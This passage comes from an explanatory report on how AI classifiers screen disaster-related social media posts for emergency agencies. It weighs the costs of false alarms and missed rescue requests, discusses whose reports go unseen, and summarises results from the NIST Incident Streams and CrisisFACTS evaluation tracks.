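Most of the evidence on costs comes from interviews, from cases in which people handled the posts, and from tests on old data, because many newer systems are still prototypes. Texas A&M's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) describes an LLM that sorts posts by type of event, informativeness and type of humanitarian information. Nobody had used it during an active disaster by November 2026. *Multi-Stakeholder Disaster Insights from Social Media Using Large Language Models* presents a pipeline that writes separate reports for the press, police, medics and firefighters, but it was tested on archived tweets from HumAID. According to McCreadie and Buntain, research of this kind has had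 little impact outside universities.

### What a false alarm costs

The cost of a false alarm depends on how far it gets before somebody recognises it.

| Flagged post | How staff can dismiss it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| "They sky was ablaze tonight in Los Angeles" | Read it | Seconds |
| "Sirens everywhere!" | Look for other reports or ask the author | Minutes |
| A false plea for rescue at a real address | Visit the address | A crew's journey |

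A person can dismiss most figurative posts quickly, but a classifier can flag thousands of them. Suppose 500 alerts arrive each hour, and one person reads them in order, taking nine seconds each, or 400 an hour. The queue grows by 100 alerts an hour and holds 600 after six hours. A plea for rescue that arrives at that point waits an hour and a half because of the false alarms ahead of it, even though the classifier flagged it correctly. Sorting the queue by classifier score would shorten the wait for some posts and lengthen it for others.

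Checking a post takes longer than reading it. If each check takes three minutes, one person can check 240 posts in a 12-hour shift. At a precision of 4%, as in the earlier example of a live stream, about ten of them would be real reports.

The 11 emergency workers whom Purohit and colleagues interviewed described the work of checking social media posts. One, who works in meteorology, put considerable effort into separating useful posts from exaggeration. Another, from a state transport department, said state agencies have to confirm information from social media before displaying it. When people leave out their location, a county planner's team replies to ask where they are, but some don't want to tell the government. The interviews don't measure how long this work takes.

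Few emergency agencies have staff to spare for monitoring social media. In the 2018 survey, over 60% of the answers about roles came from people with more than one role in their organisation. County managers rated a lack of staff and the fear of information overload as the two most important barriers to collecting information from social media. A precise classifier would help with both problems, but one that raises many false alarms would add to the overload.

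False posts, not figurative ones, caused the wasted journeys after the Noto earthquake and the stopped trains in Lancaster. Agencies are unlikely to send out a crew over a misread metaphor if someone reads each alert first.

A crew searching for a house that hasn't collapsed can't answer another call. To measure how much this delays other rescues, researchers would need dispatch records showing which calls were waiting and which crews were free. The accounts from Noto show that some journeys were wasted, but they don't measure any delay to other rescues.

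Repeated false alarms may also lead staff to ignore a tool, but the evidence is indirect. Respondents in 2022 chose unverified information as the second most critical barrier to using social media. Purohit and colleagues also note that practitioners commonly complain that current methods don't detect enough misleading posts. Managers can hold these views without having used a classifier, so this evidence doesn't show that false alarms caused the distrust. A better test would measure how often staff follow up alerts before and after a run of false ones.

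### What a missed report costs

Some people ask for help online because they can't get it by phone, as happened during Hurricane Harvey in 2017. A missed post could leave them waiting longer in a flooded house, but it may make no difference to someone who has already reached a dispatcher. The number of missed posts therefore doesn't directly measure harm, and the number of rescue tweets doesn't show how many people got help because they tweeted.

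In a 2010 survey for the American Red Cross, cited by Purohit and colleagues, 80% of the general population and 69% of the online population expected national emergency agencies to monitor social media regularly so that they could respond promptly. A person who expects this might post and wait instead of phoning again.

Agencies can receive too many messages to answer promptly. A communications officer at an emergency response centre that covers a whole continent told Purohit and colleagues that the centre received 20,000 comments during wildfires in Turkey, from people asking it to send help or thanking it afterwards. One person reading them at nine seconds each would need 50 hours. Many were probably appeals for international aid, and a classifier trained to find requests for help might not distinguish those from a plea for rescue at a particular house.

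Disaster reports can be missing or hard to find, as they were after a tornado struck Moore, Oklahoma, on 20 May 2013. Saleem, Xu and Ruths (2014), in *Novel Situational Information in Mass Emergencies*, searched 4.1 million English tweets for places along its path. They usually found a tweet about a place within minutes of the tornado reaching it. But nearly 30 minutes passed before any tweet in their data mentioned either of two primary schools that took direct hits. Tweets mentioned the Warren Theatres, a cinema that was almost empty during the storm, much sooner. Saleem and colleagues suggest that the people in the schools were busy surviving, and that few young children have smartphones.

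The first tweet found about one of the schools the tornado hit read "It hit briarwood". A keyword search for the tornado would miss it. To recognize it as a disaster report, a classifier would need two facts that aren't in the post, that Briarwood was a school and that a tornado had just passed.

Among the tweets that traced the tornado's path, 70% had no hashtag, and 25% had neither a hashtag nor an obvious keyword. If a search by hashtag and keyword collected the other 75%, and a classifier then found 80% of those, the agency would see only 60% of the useful tweets, even though the classifier's published recall would be 80%.

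Saleem and colleagues had a 10% sample of all tweets, so earlier tweets about the schools may exist. Radar was also tracking the tornado, and the researchers don't claim that tweets would have helped responders in Moore. They chose well-documented disasters so they could compare the tweets with what happened.

They also searched for the names of the people who died in the Moore tornado and in floods in Alberta, Canada, a month later. They found none in the two hours they studied around the tornado or in just over a day of the floods. An agency can't take the absence of reported deaths as a sign that nobody has died.

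A missed post matters most when it is the only one about an emergency. If a classifier finds 80% of real reports and its errors are independent, it has a 20% chance of missing a single post about a collapsed house. With three posts about the house, the chance of missing all of them is

0.2³ = 0.008

or less than 1%. Neighbours often use similar words, though, so a classifier that rejects one of their posts is likelier to reject the others too.

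### Who is likelier to be missed?

People without a reliable internet connection may never post. A night-time tornado in March 2023 killed 17 people in and around the small town of Rolling Fork, Mississippi, where about 30% of residents lived in rented mobile homes and more than 20% lived in poverty. According to Claims Journal's *Study Explores Social Media's Role in Tornado Disaster Communication* (2026), emergency and weather officials named poor broadband as one of the barriers to getting information to rural areas. A resident who can't receive a warning online probably can't post a plea for help either.

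An agency's choice of platform also affects whose reports it sees. According to Purohit and colleagues, younger people in the United States prefer Instagram, older people prefer Facebook, and Hispanic and Black people are over-represented on TikTok. An agency that screens only X would hear less from all of these groups. The emergency workers interviewed also saw important information on WhatsApp, WeChat and Nextdoor, where agencies have trouble collecting it. One worried that choosing a platform could look like taking a political side.

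Classifiers also miss reports in languages other than English because the main training collections are mostly in English. They may work less well for some English speakers too. The LLMs that Imran and colleagues tested did worse on English tweets from outside English-speaking countries. Dialect could explain part of that difference, but so could the disasters, which differed between the two groups. A fairer test would compare posts about one disaster by speakers of different dialects.

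Differences in how many people post and how well the classifier reads their posts multiply. Suppose 100 families need rescue in each of two districts. In the first, 30 families post publicly and the classifier finds 80% of their posts. In the second, 10 families post and the classifier finds only half, because they write in a language it handles badly. The agency gets 24 alerts from the first district and five from the second. If it sent crews in proportion to the alerts, the first district would get nearly five times as many, although both need the same help. Lowering the threshold would find more of the 10 posts in the second district, but it would not find the 90 families who didn't post.

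### Why a correct alert can be useless

Many posts about a disaster only repeat the news. Olteanu, Vieweg and Castillo, who studied 26 crises, told the magazine Emergency Management that a reader looking for information the media don't have would need to skip about 80% of crisis-related tweets, and more than 90% to find eyewitness accounts. These estimates seem to follow from who wrote the tweets. On average, 42% came from traditional and internet media, 38% from outsiders and 9% from eyewitnesses. The researchers call the estimates lower bounds because not every remaining tweet will be useful.

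All of those tweets relate to a crisis, so a classifier that flagged every one and nothing else would have perfect precision for relevance. At least four in five of its alerts would still give the agency nothing new.

Figurative language can make a post about a real disaster too vague to act on. During the Alberta floods, one resident wrote that a park was "swimming in a pool", and another described Calgary's Stampede grounds as "underwater completely". Both posts report a real flood, so a classifier would be right to flag them. But the Stampede grounds have stands more than 50 feet high, and Saleem and colleagues could not tell what the writer meant. People confined to their homes also tended to photograph whatever they could see from there, so many pictures showed back gardens and gave little idea of how the water was spreading.

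Some posts omit even the basics, as Molek and colleagues found when they checked urgent requests for details such as a location.

Pictures and videos can supply some of the information that a post's text leaves out. The interviewee who works in meteorology valued videos because they show how deep the water is and whether it has entered houses. The county planner had used pictures and videos to find flooded places that nobody had reported through other channels. A classifier that uses only text could reject a post because of its caption, and the agency would then miss the picture.

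Paid assessors at NIST judged pictures differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated tweets with images at 0.62 on average and tweets without them at 0.49. Among images, though, Buntain and colleagues report that the assessors gave the lowest priority to pictures of damage and the highest to weather forecasts. The two groups may have had different uses in mind. A picture of one damaged roof adds little to a general account of a storm, but it could help a county team decide which street to inspect.

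### Scoring systems by their value to responders

In the Incident Streams track, which ran from 2018 to 2021, NIST tried to measure how useful systems would be to an emergency officer. Each system had to assign tweets to 25 types of information and score their priority. The organisers counted six types as actionable: requests for goods or services, requests for search and rescue, calls to evacuate, emerging threats, new developments within the disaster, and newly available services. By the end, assessors had labelled 136,263 tweets from 98 crises.

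The organisers calculated F1 for all 25 types and separately for the six actionable ones. For priority, they calculated F1 over four levels and the correlation between the systems' scores and the assessors' ratings. *I-AID* describes another of the track's measures, accumulated alert worth:

alert worth = ½ × (average worth of high-priority tweets + average worth of other tweets)

Each tweet's worth depends on the priority the system gave it and whether it deserved an alert. The measure averages worth separately for urgent and non-urgent tweets, then weights the two averages equally to give a total between −1 and +1. Each urgent tweet therefore carries more weight when urgent tweets are rare. If 10 tweets in 1,000 are urgent, a missed report lowers the total about 99 times as much as a false alarm that loses the same worth. That ratio comes from the share of tweets that are urgent, and an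 agency's own estimate of the harm could be very different.

The systems did poorly by these standards. In 2021, the organisers compared the best system from each of five teams. Accuracy for information types was about 0.85 to 0.91, but F1 was only about 0.15 to 0.35. Accuracy was probably high because most of the 25 types don't apply to any given tweet, and a system gets credit for leaving them out. Scores for the actionable types were generally lower than for all types together.

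Scores also fell when assessors labelled more tweets from each crisis, including some that the systems had ranked lower. Buntain and colleagues suggest that these tweets were harder for systems trained on many different crises because they were more specific to one event. Search-and-rescue requests were among the rarest and highest-priority types, so systems had few examples of some of the posts they most needed to recognise.

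The priority labels are uncertain too. Assessors rated about 1% of tweets "critical" in earlier years, but more than 10% in one of the 2021 rounds. The organisers suspected a change in how they collected the tweets or in how assessors judged them. They couldn't measure how often assessors agreed, because they had too little money and time for several people to assess the same tweet.

Another weakness of Incident Streams was that a system could earn credit for 50 tweets about the same closed road. CrisisFACTS, the track that followed it in 2022 and 2023, changed the task to deal with such repetition. Systems received news articles and posts from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook, and had to list each day's important developments. The organisers based "important" on the form that US responders fill in to report on an incident, which covers matters such as casualties, evacuations, damage, and shortages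 of food, water or medicine.

For the second year, Buntain, Horne and colleagues (2023), in *CrisisFACTS 2023*, describe how assessors read the systems' combined output and marked passages as useful, poor, redundant or lagged. "Poor" passages were confusing or lacked a critical detail. "Redundant" ones repeated something from the same day, and "lagged" ones repeated an earlier day's news. Useful facts earned 1 point, redundant facts 0.5 and everything else 0. Two scores followed:

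precision = points for the facts a system returned / number of facts it returned

recall = points for the facts a system returned / number of facts from all systems that earned points

The organisers call these scores "redundancy" and "comprehensiveness". A higher "redundancy" score is better, despite the name.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best system, using GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
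| Second best, using Llama 13B | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Organisers' better baseline | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Lowest-scoring system | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

About half of what the best system returned was useful, but it found less than a fifth of the useful facts found by all the systems combined. A duty officer relying on its summary would have missed most of the day's known developments.

Part of the low recall comes from the test itself. The organisers pooled only the 32 highest-ranked items from each system per day, so one system could hardly cover a day with more than 100 useful facts. They also suspected that their software had failed to merge some duplicates, which would lower every system's recall. The test also overstates recall in one way, because a fact that no system found doesn't count as missed.

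Assessors reviewed items that systems had ranked as important, and more than half of their labels marked the material as unclear, repeated or out of date. They applied 9,927 "useful" labels, 4,447 "poor", 3,207 "redundant" and 3,025 "lagged". Some passages got more than one label because at least two people assessed each event.

Automatic scoring can hide these faults. One system that used GPT-3.5 produced the summaries closest in meaning to the assessors' reference text, as measured by BERTScore, but its F1 for useful facts was only 0.11, no better than the baseline.

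LLMs seem to improve coverage but bring other problems. In the 2022 round of CrisisFACTS, a GPT-3 system described by Pereira (2023) covered more facts than any other in the manual assessment, but repeated itself a lot. *Crisis2Sum*, which used the CrisisFACTS data for further tests, found that LLMs tended to fail at writing long, informative summaries. These results come from older models, and the track has no scores for 2026 models because it ended after 2023, when no experienced team was available to run it.

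### Should an agency depend on these tools?

In tests, the systems missed most known developments, which supports the argument that agencies shouldn't depend on automated screening. People without an internet connection never appear in the data. Platforms can also restrict access to posts, as Twitter did, and a disaster can cut off the network when an agency needs it. An agency that advertises its monitoring may make things worse by encouraging people to post instead of calling.

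Supporters reply that an agency loses information if it ignores any of its sources, including social media. McCreadie and Buntain measured this for eight disasters from the 2022 round of CrisisFACTS by counting how many of the facts that systems found came from each source.

| Source | Share of facts found there | Share found only there |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 66% | 32% |
| News articles | 54% | 23% |
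| Reddit | 13% | Few |
| Facebook | 3% | Few |

An agency would have missed about a third of the facts without Twitter and nearly a quarter without news articles. These figures probably favour Twitter somewhat, because assessors drew part of their list of facts from tweets already labelled high priority. Facebook's share is low partly because the collection included only top-level posts from public pages and groups, not the comments.

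Purohit and colleagues similarly conclude from their interviews that social media is a supplementary source. They recommend software that helps people do more, with a person still involved in each decision.

Missing a report usually does less harm when an agency wants a general picture of a disaster than when it is looking for people who need rescue. If a classifier misses a tweet about a flooded road, a news report, a camera or another tweet may fill the gap. But when a family posts because nobody answers their emergency call, that post may be the only source. If the classifier rejects it, nothing else would reveal the mistake. An agency can use the same classifier for both purposes, but for rescue requests it needs a lower threshold for flagging posts, more people to read them and a clear public message that posting doesn't replace calling.
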